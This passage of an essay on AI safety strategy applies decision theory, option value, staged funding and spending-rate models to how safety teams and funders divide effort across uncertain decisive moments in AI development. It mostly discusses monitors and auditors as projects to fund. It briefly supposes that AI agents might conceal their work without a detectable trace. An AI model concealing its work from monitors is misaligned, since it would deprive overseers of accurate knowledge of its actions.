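Greaves and colleagues accept that someone may be averse to risk in how the world turns out. Their objection is to aversion to risk in one's own contribution. In their example, a coin toss decides whether the world will contain 10 units of good (heads) or none (tails) if the agent does nothing. Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. The world therefore ends up with 20 or 10 under A, and with 10 or slightly more than 20 under B. B is better for the world, since it offers the same chance of 10 and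 swaps the chance of 20 for an equal chance of something better. But a person who fears making no difference will choose A if the bonus is small enough. If that person's utility is the square root of the good they add, A wins for any bonus below 20 units. (The paper puts the limit at 2.5, which doesn't follow from its numbers.)

They also show how this attitude can leave a group worse off. Suppose two people each choose between saving two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, and a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. The pair will save four lives whether both play safe or both gamble, but if they play safe they also cause the small harm twice.

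Suppose exactly one of two events will be decisive, and two safety teams must choose projects before knowing which. A specific project is worth 100 points if it aims at the right event and nothing otherwise, while a robust project is worth 45 points in either case. If each team wants to be sure of having helped, both will choose robust work, for a total of 90 points. If each prepares for a different event, the total is certain to be 100, although one team's work will be worth nothing. People who want the field to be well hedged should therefore be willing to risk their own project being the one that doesn't help, and funders shouldn't treat the unlucky team as a failure.

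If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, risk aversion doesn't change how the field should divide its effort, because cautious and risk-neutral people both want the highest chance of avoiding catastrophe. Risk aversion makes a difference when some outcomes are much worse than others, and it then favours the candidates that could lead to the worst ones. It can also lead a single donor to give everything to one project. Buchak notes that if everyone else is supporting charity A, a risk-avoidant donor should give everything to B, to hedge "our" bet.

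Distrust of the probabilities is a better reason to split. Suppose a funder thinks automation has somewhere between a 30% and a 70% chance of being decisive, and that otherwise a law will be. If preparing for the right event is worth 100 points and preparing for the wrong one is worth nothing, putting all the money into automation has an expected value between 30 and 70. Dividing the money equally, with constant returns, has an expected value of 50 whatever the true probability is. One rule Buchak discusses takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. A pessimist who puts three quarters of the weight on the lowest would value funding only automation at 40 and dividing the money at 50. This calculation assumes that the rest of the world is the same in both cases, so it suits a funder large enough to shape the whole response better than one researcher.

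None of this makes it wrong for people to care about their own impact. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people may want a more meaningful life, which is a different aim from making the world go well. A researcher who would give up after one wasted project also has a practical reason to choose something safer.

### Is the field betting too heavily on early AI?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends giving early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. A minister who hears that experts disagree may pick the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

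He has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. They hedge strongly against early AI, and he suspects that some have gone further and are betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything the field is working on. But he hears many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and he thinks the field probably undervalues projects that take five years or more. One of his examples is founding the field of AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to do this when the two met ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

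A commenter accepted the case for planning with a broad distribution but denied that the field hedges well against early AI. The commenter had seen almost no research reports that asked how to solve post-alignment problems on short timelines. These are problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers wanted, such as misuse, mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Most research agendas on them propose more research. The commenter's own essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026), argues that research won't solve them within a decade, and asks the people who write these agendas to say what should happen if AI arrives first. Its preferred answer is to pause AI development, though it doubts that a pause is achievable.

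Ord and the commenter could both be right, since they are talking about different parts of the field. Alignment research may lean towards scenarios where AI comes early, while research on the other problems assumes plenty of time. In Ord's view, some of that slower research is the long-timeline work the field needs more of. The commenter objects that nothing else will cover those problems if AI comes early.

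Leaning towards early AI isn't necessarily a mistake either. The allocation rule applies to total effort by each deadline, including future work. Suppose an early scenario has a weight of 0.25 and a late one 0.75, and the field can do 100 researcher-years of work before the early deadline. If it will do another 100 before the late deadline, the early scenario should get 50 in total and the late one 150, so half of today's effort should go to the early scenario. If it will do another 300, the totals should be 100 and 300, so all of today's effort should go to the early scenario. Focusing on early AI now may therefore be a sensible hedge, provided that later work can replace work done now. Ord's slow projects are the exception, because a larger field in 2033 can't make up for not having started them in 2027.

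### What the data can show

No public data show how the field divides its money or staff among the dates or events it is preparing for, so the existing counts provide only indirect evidence.

Manifund's list of philanthropic funders shows that a few organisations largely determine how effort is divided across candidates. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the listed total for 2026. Adding Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation brings the share to more than four fifths. These funders are too large to pick one candidate and trust others to cover the rest. If they shared a mistake about timelines, it would affect most of the field, though the list doesn't show whether they have made one.

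*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* roughly estimates that, of about 620 technical staff, 100 were at organisations that mainly test AI models and about 120 were in interpretability. Only about 12 were in agent foundations and other theoretical research, which probably takes longest to become useful. This supports Ord's suspicion only weakly, because theory may be small because few people are good at it or funders doubt its value, and interpretability could help with either early or late AI. The categories are also loosely defined. A reader who had worked at one of the listed centres guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff belonged in the count.

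By the same estimates, about 135 people work at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, only 10 of them American. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts and reported urgent concern that policy wasn't ready. Both fit Ord's view that governments prepare too little. But the survey measured opinions rather than preparations, and the institute ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

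Asking the field's leaders about their timelines wouldn't settle the matter either. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. If so, the field could drift towards working on early scenarios without anyone deciding it should, because the people who would have worked on late ones never joined.

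Even if funders asked grantees which events and dates they were preparing for, people who disagreed about how much weight to give each candidate moment could draw opposite conclusions from the answers.

### Obstacles to a good hedge

Projects that prepare for different events may still fail together. Suppose a monitor and a method for checking AI-written research each have a 50% chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 25% chance that both fail. If both depend on models continuing to reason in readable text, and there is a 30% chance that models won't, the chance that both fail rises to about 36%. A funder can look for such shared assumptions before counting two projects as a hedge.

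Much of the field's funding depends on the value of AI companies, which makes it another shared bet. Forethought expects investments in today's leading companies to do best if AI comes early. On longer timelines, a slump could cut their value or new companies could overtake them. Late scenarios might then have less funding than planners expect, which weakens the argument for leaving them to later researchers.

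Specialists can't always move to the groups where the table allocates more people. In the example, someone in the overcrowded first group would achieve more in the third if they were at least a sixth as productive there as in the first. But that advantage shrinks as others move, and retraining uses up time before the deadline. If the third candidate is 18 months away and retraining takes a year, only six months are left for research. It is often easier to steer newcomers than to move experts, though Forethought warns that short timelines leave little time to train anyone. It adds that a research community built for early AI could turn to other problems if AI came later, so the mismatch may be easier to correct in that case.

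Preparing for early AI can also damage preparation for late AI. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if this work became too prominent and seemed too confident, it would look silly when AI failed to arrive on schedule, and people might then ignore the likelier, later danger. He thought the field could guard against this. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many people have heard of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027* and mistook it for a firm prediction rather than an illustration. Judging by the forecasts of November 2026, an uneventful 2027 is less likely than it was when Ord wrote, but still possible.

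The danger comes mostly from naming a single year. In the distribution that Ord quotes from Kokotajlo, 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the chance of this happening by then was only 27%. A team seeking funding to prepare for an early deadline can avoid this danger by giving the probability along with the date and saying in advance what it will do if the date passes.

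## Waiting, learning and keeping options open

Instead of committing to a project today, the team could spend six months finding out which event is likely to be decisive, or start a small project that it can drop. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for decisions that people can't undo, such as building on wild land.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can itself be a reason to restrict an activity. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

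Both results rest on option value. Suppose that from next year onwards, building on a piece of land is worth 60. Preserving it is worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds, and the owner will know which in a year. An owner who has to choose now should build, since 60 beats an average of 50. An owner who can wait will preserve the land in the good case and build in the bad one, for an average of 80. The option value is the difference between 80 and 60. In general, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, it is

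$$OV = E\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E\big[V(a,\theta)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\theta$ is what the owner will learn. In the first term, the owner chooses after learning $\theta$, and in the second, before. The difference can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore the news. It is zero if no news comes or if the owner would do the same thing whatever the news. But if building now would earn an extra 25 in the first year, an option value of 20 doesn't justify waiting.

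The landowner keeps both choices by waiting, but a safety team that waits may lose one. If a result misses the decisive moment, the chance to use it is as hard to recover as a felled forest. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in climate policy. Nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions, which favours waiting for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and some of their damage is permanent, which favours acting early.

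Pindyck's simplest model shows how large the first effect can be. A government can pay once to end a source of pollution whose future harm it can't predict. If the harm has no upward or downward trend, the government should wait until the expected benefit is at least $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$ times the cost, where

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

With a discount rate $r$ of 4% a year and harm that fluctuates by 20% a year ($\sigma$), $\gamma$ is 2, so the benefit has to be twice the cost to justify acting now. The required ratio is lower if the chance to act can also disappear, at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, because $r + \lambda$ then replaces $r$ in the formula. At 5.5% a month, one of the hazard rates used earlier for the team, the benefit needs to be only about 1.18 times the cost. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker when the opportunity may not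 last two years than it is in a slow environmental problem.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the team has a 45% chance of picking the right project today, and six months of study would raise this to 65%. The wrong project is worth nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that the delay makes the team miss a deadline that it would otherwise have met. Waiting is better if

$$0.65\,(1-q) > 0.45 \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < 1 - \frac{0.45}{0.65} \approx 31\%$$

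Whether the delay is justified depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on the 20-point gap between them. A rise from 75% to 95% would justify it only if $q$ were below 21%.

Here $q$ is the chance that the deadline falls in the six months after the project could first have been usable, given that it hasn't come earlier. The chance that it falls in the next six months is irrelevant, because neither plan would produce anything by then. In the pooled table of six candidates, the chance of being in time drops from 69.5% in month 15 to 48% in month 21, so $q$ is 30.9% and the team is almost exactly at the break-even point. With the team's original three dates, the chance drops from 80% to 50%, so $q$ is 37.5% and the team should start now.

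If the hazard rate is constant, this improvement could justify a delay of at most about 12 months at a rate of 3% a month, and less than 5 months at 8%.

The case for waiting is weaker if the wrong project still does some good. If it is worth 40% as much as the right one, the two sides of the comparison become 0.79 and 0.67, and $q$ has to be below 15% for waiting to be better. A team choosing between projects that overlap a lot should rarely wait to find out which is better.

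*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can only help if people will be better informed later or the action will become more valuable. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which suggests a third plan, in which the team starts on its best guess now, keeps learning, and switches in month 6 if another project looks better.

Suppose the team has a 40% chance of choosing the right project first and sticking with it, and a 25% chance of switching to the right project. It then ends up with the right project 65% of the time, the same as if it had waited, but often six months sooner. If the right choice doesn't depend on the date, the pooled table gives a 39.8% chance of having the right project ready in time (0.40 × 69.5% + 0.25 × 48%), compared with about 31% for either committing now or waiting.

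This plan could waste up to six months of work. Doing nothing in the meantime therefore makes sense mainly if starting is expensive or ties up people who couldn't easily switch projects. If the team would learn which project is right by doing the work, waiting is even worse, because the study would have less evidence to draw on.

### Paying for one stage at a time

An early result can be valuable even if nobody installs it. A three-month pilot of the monitor might show that agents conceal their work without leaving a detectable trace, which would save the team the work of finishing it. If the pilot succeeds, it might produce test cases that other groups can build on. The team could also finish a working version and shelve it until developers need it.

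*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models research that moves through a fixed series of stages. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, receives the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any point. Paying for a stage brings the project closer to completion and reveals something about what the finished project will be worth. Sometimes it only provides information. A seismic survey, for example, doesn't change how much oil is in the ground, but it may save a company from drilling a dry well.

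Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, give a two-stage example that fits the monitor well. Suppose the pilot costs $1 million, the rest of the work costs $9 million, and the finished monitor is worth $8 million on average. If the team had to pay for everything at the outset, it would expect to lose $2 million. But suppose the pilot will show that the monitor is really worth either $14 million or $2 million, with even odds. The team will continue only in the first case, so its expected gain is

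$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(14 - 9) = 1.5 \text{ million dollars}$$

Half the time, the team will spend $1 million and have no monitor. The project was worth starting only because the team could stop, though a funder may see that outcome as a failure.

Weitzman and colleagues studied whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They asked whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further, and objected to asking whether the country should build a whole industry at once. In their main case, a $10 billion programme was worth continuing as long as the fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil, even though the industry itself would have lost money at that cost.

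When a project has many small stages, Roberts and Weitzman's rule is to continue if

$$C \le \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\mu/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}$$

$C$ is the expected cost of finishing, $\mu$ is the expected benefit and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that benefit. $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Suppose finishing costs $10 million and the expected benefit is $5 million. With a standard deviation of $5 million, the right side is $7.6 million and the team should stop. With a standard deviation of $10 million, the right side is $11.4 million and the team should carry on. Greater uncertainty makes the project more attractive because the team can benefit from good outcomes and abandon the project if the outcome looks bad.

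The rule assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost. More projects, including less promising ones, are worth starting if most of the uncertainty disappears early, and fewer are if it lasts until the final stage. The model takes the order of the stages as given, but a team that can choose the order should put cheap, informative tests first. The team also doesn't need to review the project constantly. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would give nearly the full benefit.

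Their model leaves out timing, so it has no deadline. In the pilot example, suppose the finished monitor has a chance $q$ of coming too late to be worth anything. The pilot is then worth running only if $14(1-q)$ exceeds 11, which requires $q$ to be below 21%. On the pooled table, even the rushed monitor has about a 30% chance of being late, so the team should drop this version of the project. Staging makes lateness more likely if the team stops work during each review.

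### What it is worth to learn which moment is decisive

Let $V_i(a)$ be the value of project $a$ if candidate $i$ is decisive. The value of learning which candidate it is, before choosing a project, is

$$VOI = \sum_i p_i \max_a V_i(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i p_i V_i(a)$$

In the earlier table of projects and candidates, the outside auditors were the best choice without further information, with an expected value of 39.5 points. A team that knew the decisive event could always choose the best project for it and would average 56 points, so the information is worth 16.5 points. If 100 points are worth $10 million, the team should pay at most $1.65 million for perfect information. If the team has to wait for it, and the delay reduces every project's value by the same proportion, waiting is better than choosing now only when that reduction is less than about 29%.

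The team could investigate one candidate at a time, since no study is likely to settle the whole question. Some candidates are much more worth investigating than others.

| What the team learns | Best project if yes | Best project if no | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a threshold or deployment decision is decisive | Dangerous-capability tests | Monitor | 10 |
| Whether the automation of AI research is decisive | Monitor | Auditors | 9 |
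| Whether the handover of safety work is decisive | Monitor or auditors | Auditors | 0 |
| Whether the period just before superintelligence is decisive | Auditors | Monitor | 0.5 |
| Whether something else is decisive | Auditors | Monitor | 1 |

Automation has the largest weight but isn't the most valuable candidate to investigate. The handover has a 20% chance of being decisive, but learning whether it is would be worth nothing to this team, because the auditors are at least as good as any other option either way. A study of automation that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 4.9 points, compared with 9 for one that was always right.

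Much discussion of AI forecasts may be worthless in the same way. *Enough about AI timelines* urges people to choose work that holds up under any timeline and to spend less time debating dates. Its example is a campaign to pause AI development, whose demand would be the same whether AI was two years away or ten. The argument is sound for that campaign but not for a team whose best project depends on how far away AI is.

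Information can also be worth less than the option value, because Arrow and Fisher's measure assumes that someone has kept their options open. If committing now is clearly best, later information may be worth nothing to the team, even though it would have been worth something to a team that had waited. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that the two quantities are distinct, and that some results change when people can commit partially.

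A little information helps most when the options are nearly tied. Roberts and Weitzman found that if two projects look equally good and some uncertainty remains, it is always worth learning a little more before choosing, however costly the research. In their model, the first small piece of evidence costs almost nothing and can still change the choice. This seems to apply to the team, since the auditors and the monitor are nearly tied. But the team may not be able to start with such a small step. If the smallest useful study takes three months, the team could lose more by delaying both projects than it gains by picking the better one.

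### Will the answer come in time?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should wait for the uncertainty about AI's arrival to clear up. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen until the events are already underway, when it will be too late for anything except the crudest responses. According to Wiblin, Ord can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Ord notes that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. But a forecast can move a long way without becoming more certain, and the team can't count on news moving it in a particular direction. Weitzman and colleagues make it a condition of their model that an estimate already includes any change people expect. If the team thinks next year's evidence will probably bring the deadline forward, it should bring its own estimate forward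 today.

Ord's claim is mainly about dates. People may learn sooner which event matters, because that depends partly on how developers behave. For example, if a developer changes how it trains or deploys models after crossing a capability threshold, thresholds probably do matter. If it carries on as before, the team should give them less weight. METR already thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, so some of this evidence could arrive within months. It would also bear on the most valuable question in the table.

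For automation, the team could track how often people intervene when AI agents do research, which OpenAI has already reported for its own agents. A steep fall would suggest that automation was close, though it wouldn't prove that automation was the decisive event. A law usually gives more notice, since legislators publish drafts and hold votes before it takes effect. Measuring the strength of Davidson's feedback loop between AI labour and AI progress would matter for the field, but given the team's numbers it would hardly affect the choice of project.

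A signal also has to arrive early enough to act on. The rushed monitor takes 15 months to build and install, so a warning six months before the decisive moment is too late for a team that hasn't started. A team that has already built it needs only the three months for installation. Ord may be right that the answer will come late, but how late a warning can usefully come depends on what people have prepared. His argument is a good reason to build things that developers can install quickly, and to keep testing them against new models so that they still work when the warning comes.

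### How fast should funders spend?

Funders can save money for later, which gives them an option that researchers mostly lack. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of how quickly they should use it up. The model treats all the money set aside for AI risk as belonging to one funder, who each year decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The rest earns a return. With their best guesses for the inputs, money $M$ and research $R$ change at the rates

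$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot R = x_R^{0.3} - 0.03R$$

where $x_R$ and $x_I$ are yearly spending on research and influence. Doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research in that year, which penalises a last-minute rush. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in just under three years. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.

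Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success, $Q$, is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$. The 2% discount rate covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. (The essay gives slightly different figures for some of the hard cases in different places.)

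| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the funder's objective by 12–39% for a median AGI date of 2030 and by 2–12% for a median of 2050. When the problem is hard, the funder does better to spend more immediately if AGI is near, but if AGI is far away, to let its money grow until it can afford the steep part of the success curve.

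The range of 5–35% comes from treating each set of inputs as known. Cook later ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them at once. In that simulation, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with two rates was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples and let the funder spend money after a final warning, which probably lowered the rates. Still, a funder who was unsure of the inputs had much better grounds for spending 6% a year than 35%.

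Cook and Corlouer call the final warning a "fire alarm". When it sounds, the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. A warning that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months raised the objective by 36% compared with no warning. A warning that let the funder spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also increased the best rate of spending before the alarm.

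These two gains are less reliable than the spending rates. The model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so the relative value of late spending depends on whether one counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The rates in the table avoid this problem because they assume no warning. The gains also compare a world with a warning to one without, and a funder can't simply bring about a warning. Still, the gains suggest that a plan for the final months could be worth a lot.

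In the model, it is seldom best to bet on long timelines, which means saving money for a late AGI while believing that AGI will probably come early. This bet makes sense only if success is very unlikely now but a few decades of preparation would make it much more likely. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. In one such case, the median AGI date was 2030, but the chance of success if AGI came that year was only 0.1%. The opposite bet, spending quickly even with a median date of 2050, can be best when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence soon fades or becomes expensive.

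An earlier model, in which a funder can choose its spending only once every ten years, gives much lower spending rates. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI hasn't arrived. If it is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

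Much of the gap comes from how the two models define success. In the ten-year model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI values whatever money is left, on a logarithmic scale. Spending the last of it would be an extreme loss, so the funder always keeps a reserve. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and it recommended spending far more each decade, in some cases all of the capital at once. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. Their funder has to build up influence, which fades and grows more expensive, and a decade's research would lose much of its effect if done in one year. In the ten-year model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which makes waiting safer.

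Both sets of rates are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer used a median forecast of 2040, taken from Metaculus in October 2022. Forecasts have since become much shorter, which by itself would usually raise the recommended spending rate. Their estimate of at least $4 billion for AI risk was a share of the effective altruism community's roughly $32 billion. Of that total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his fortune, the community's money had grown by roughly 6% a year since 2015, well below the 20% that the model uses as its starting rate. When they tested 5% growth, the best spending rate was lower but still above what funders were spending.

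New money has more than replaced what FTX would have provided. In 2026 alone, the funders on Manifund's list expect to give almost half the amount of capital in the 2022 model, and the new AI fortunes could add far more. With ten times the capital, the model's funder spends at a much higher rate. The model also treats research and AI capabilities as independent, although a user can approximate the link by making research cheaper over time. That omission was small in 2022, but AI agents now do a growing share of safety research. The amount of research a dollar will buy next year has therefore become one of the most important inputs, and neither model includes an estimate of it.

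## A full valuation with numbers, and the errors to check for

Once a planner has estimated the dates, weights and values, the remaining work is arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. An assumption made at one step can overturn a conclusion reached at another.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects that cost the same. The three candidates for the decisive moment might be a decision to deploy a model (A), the automation of AI research (B), and the last months before superintelligence (C). One project is robust, which means it is worth 1 unit at any candidate moment that comes after the project is usable. The other two are specific, one aimed at A and the other at C. Every number in the table is invented for illustration.

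| Project | Usable in month | Value at A (month 12, weight 0.25) | Value at B (month 30, weight 0.45) | Value at C (month 60, weight 0.30) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 18 | 0 (too late) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Aimed at A | 9 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.775 |
| Aimed at C | 48 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

The project aimed at A has an expected value of 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.775. It ranks first by only 0.025, and four fifths of its value comes from the least likely candidate.

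### Finishing the robust project sooner

The robust project misses A by six months. If the dates are exact, finishing it four months sooner gains nothing, because month 14 is still too late for A and the project was already in time for B and C. Finishing it eight months sooner makes it usable in month 10, which adds A's full weight of 0.25.

For the last two columns below, we instead assume that each candidate's date is normally distributed around the month given, with a standard deviation of 6 months.

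| Robust project usable in | Value, exact dates | Gain | Value, 6-month spread | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 0.75 | | 0.78 | |
| Month 14 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Month 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

The spread makes the four-month speed-up more valuable because there is now a 21% chance that A falls between months 14 and 18. It makes the eight-month speed-up less valuable because the faster version is no longer certain to be ready for A. There is a 37% chance that A comes before month 10, when even the faster version is too late, and a 16% chance that it comes after month 18, when the slower version would also be in time. That leaves a 47% chance that only the faster version is ready for A, which contributes 0.12 after multiplying by A's weight. The other 0.01 comes from the small chance that B arrives very early.

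If one unit is worth $10 million, the eight-month speed-up is worth $2.5 million with exact dates and $1.3 million with the spread. A funder who relied on the exact dates and paid $2 million would probably be overpaying. Whether there is a spread matters more than its size. With a standard deviation of 3 months, the two gains are 0.06 and 0.18, and with 9 months they are 0.06 and 0.12.

The spread also changes which project is best. The project aimed at A becomes usable only three months before A's expected date, so there is a 31% chance that A comes too soon for it. Its value drops from 0.775 to 0.58, which takes it from first place to last. The robust project rises to 0.78 because A might come late enough for it to help, and the project aimed at C falls to 0.73.

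### Adding leverage

Now suppose, using Levin's multipliers, that extra work achieves three times as much at A as at B, and a third as much at C as at B. With exact dates, the robust project falls to 0.55, the project aimed at C falls to 0.25, and the project aimed at A rises to 1.99, which turns the near-tie into a lead of more than three to one.

These multipliers don't fit the example's dates well. Levin used them for periods that run past 2036. If month 0 is December 2026, C falls at the end of 2031, when Levin's multiplier is 1, not 1/3. Multipliers based on the field's growth, about 21% a year for technical staff, are easier to match to the dates. A comes a year and a half before B, and C comes two and a half years after B, so the multipliers for neglectedness alone are about 1.33 for A and 0.62 for C.

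The next table compares these assumptions. The second row replaces the all-or-nothing values with a saturating curve, on which a project with three months of lead time has half its full value and each additional three months adds half of the remaining value. The last row uses the 2/3 multipliers that roughly reflect Forethought's estimates of the future's value.

| Assumptions | Robust | Aimed at A | Aimed at C |
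|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dates | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Exact dates, saturating value | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 6-month spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Exact dates, multipliers 3, 1, 1/3 | 0.55 | 1.99 | 0.25 |
| 6-month spread, multipliers 3, 1, 1/3 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 6-month spread, multipliers 1.33, 1, 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 6-month spread, multipliers 2/3, 1, 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

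### How far an input has to move

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, asks officials to calculate *switching values*. A switching value is the level an assumption would have to reach for the preferred option to lose to another or stop being worthwhile.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works this out for an imaginary project that costs £2 million to set up. If equipment cost 40% more than expected every year, the project's net benefit would fall from £582,000 to £432,000, so it would still be worth doing. The net benefit would disappear only if the set-up cost reached £2.58 million, 29% above the estimate. Officials can then judge whether an overrun of that size is likely.

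In the funder's example, the switching values with exact dates and no multipliers are close to the estimates. The project aimed at A loses its lead if its value at A falls from 2.5 to below 2.4, or if A's weight falls from 25% to below 24.2% and the other weights grow in proportion. Nobody can estimate these inputs that precisely, so the ranking is effectively a tie. With the 6-month spread, the robust project leads, but it would fall behind the project aimed at C if C's weight rose from 30% to just over 32%.

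The choice depends most on A's multiplier. With the 6-month spread and multipliers of 1 for B and C, the project aimed at A is best if A's multiplier is above about 1.5. Levin's 3 is well above that, the 1.33 from the field's growth is a little below it, and the 2/3 in the last row is well below it. So people can agree on every date, weight and effect size and still choose different projects because they disagree about leverage. Cotton-Barratt had a similar problem with his colleagues' estimates and suggested working on them more. He thought they might be easy to improve, since few people had studied them and those who had could share their reasons.

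Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Lizka's *ITN 201*, a set of notes on errors in quick estimates, advises asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction. Someone who expects AI very soon might give A a multiplier of 3 but also expect it in month 6 instead of month 12. The project aimed at A would then probably be late, so with the 6-month spread and multipliers of 1 for B and C, it would be worth 0.73, slightly less than the robust project's 0.76. But the same person might also raise A's weight from 25% to 35%, which would put the project aimed at A ahead again, at 0.94 against 0.67.

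### Learning the answer or funding more than one project

If the funder knew in advance which candidate was decisive, it would choose the project aimed at A for A, the robust project for B and the project aimed at C for C. With exact dates and no multipliers, it could expect

$$0.25 \times 2.5 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 2.5 = 1.825$$

Without this knowledge, the best choice is worth 0.775, so the knowledge is worth 1.05, more than any of the projects. The knowledge is worth 0.83 with the 6-month spread, and 0.59 with exact dates and Levin's multipliers. The last figure is lowest because the funder would already choose the project aimed at A, so the knowledge would change its choice only if A wasn't decisive.

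With exact dates, the funder could take three months to find out and lose nothing, because the project aimed at A has three months to spare. A longer investigation, of up to a year, would make that project too late for A. The other two would still be in time, so the funder could expect 1.20, which is 0.425 more than it would get by choosing today. With the spread, waiting even three months for a perfect answer lowers the gain from 0.83 to 0.65.

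A richer funder could pay for several projects. If only the best available result counts at each candidate, funding all three is worth 1.825 with exact dates, the same as knowing which candidate is decisive and funding one project. With money for two, the best choice is the two specific projects, worth 1.465. Pairing the robust project with the one aimed at A is worth 1.375, and with the one aimed at C, 1.20. A project that is a good choice on its own may therefore not belong in the best portfolio.

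### Errors to check for

Some errors are hard to spot in the final figures but leave signs in the working.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting neglectedness in both leverage and effect size | The notes give the same reason for both numbers, such as "hardly anyone else will be ready" |
| Forgetting the delay before use | The usable date is the day the research ends |
| Crediting work that others would have done in time | There is no date for when someone else would have an equivalent result |
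| Averaging dates before computing value | The calculation uses one date overall, or one date per candidate, with no range |
| Reporting a ranking that small changes reverse | The ranking comes without switching values, or they lie well inside the range of reasonable estimates |

**Neglectedness.** Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, explains how people double count when they score causes on these three criteria. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, but its neglect may also raise its score on importance, because the problem remains serious, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Most of the case for working on the problem then rests on its neglect.

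In the example, the funder might have given the project aimed at A a value of 2.5 because few other tools would be ready in month 12. If the multipliers also represent neglectedness, the funder should leave them out. Without them, the project's lead with exact dates shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.025.

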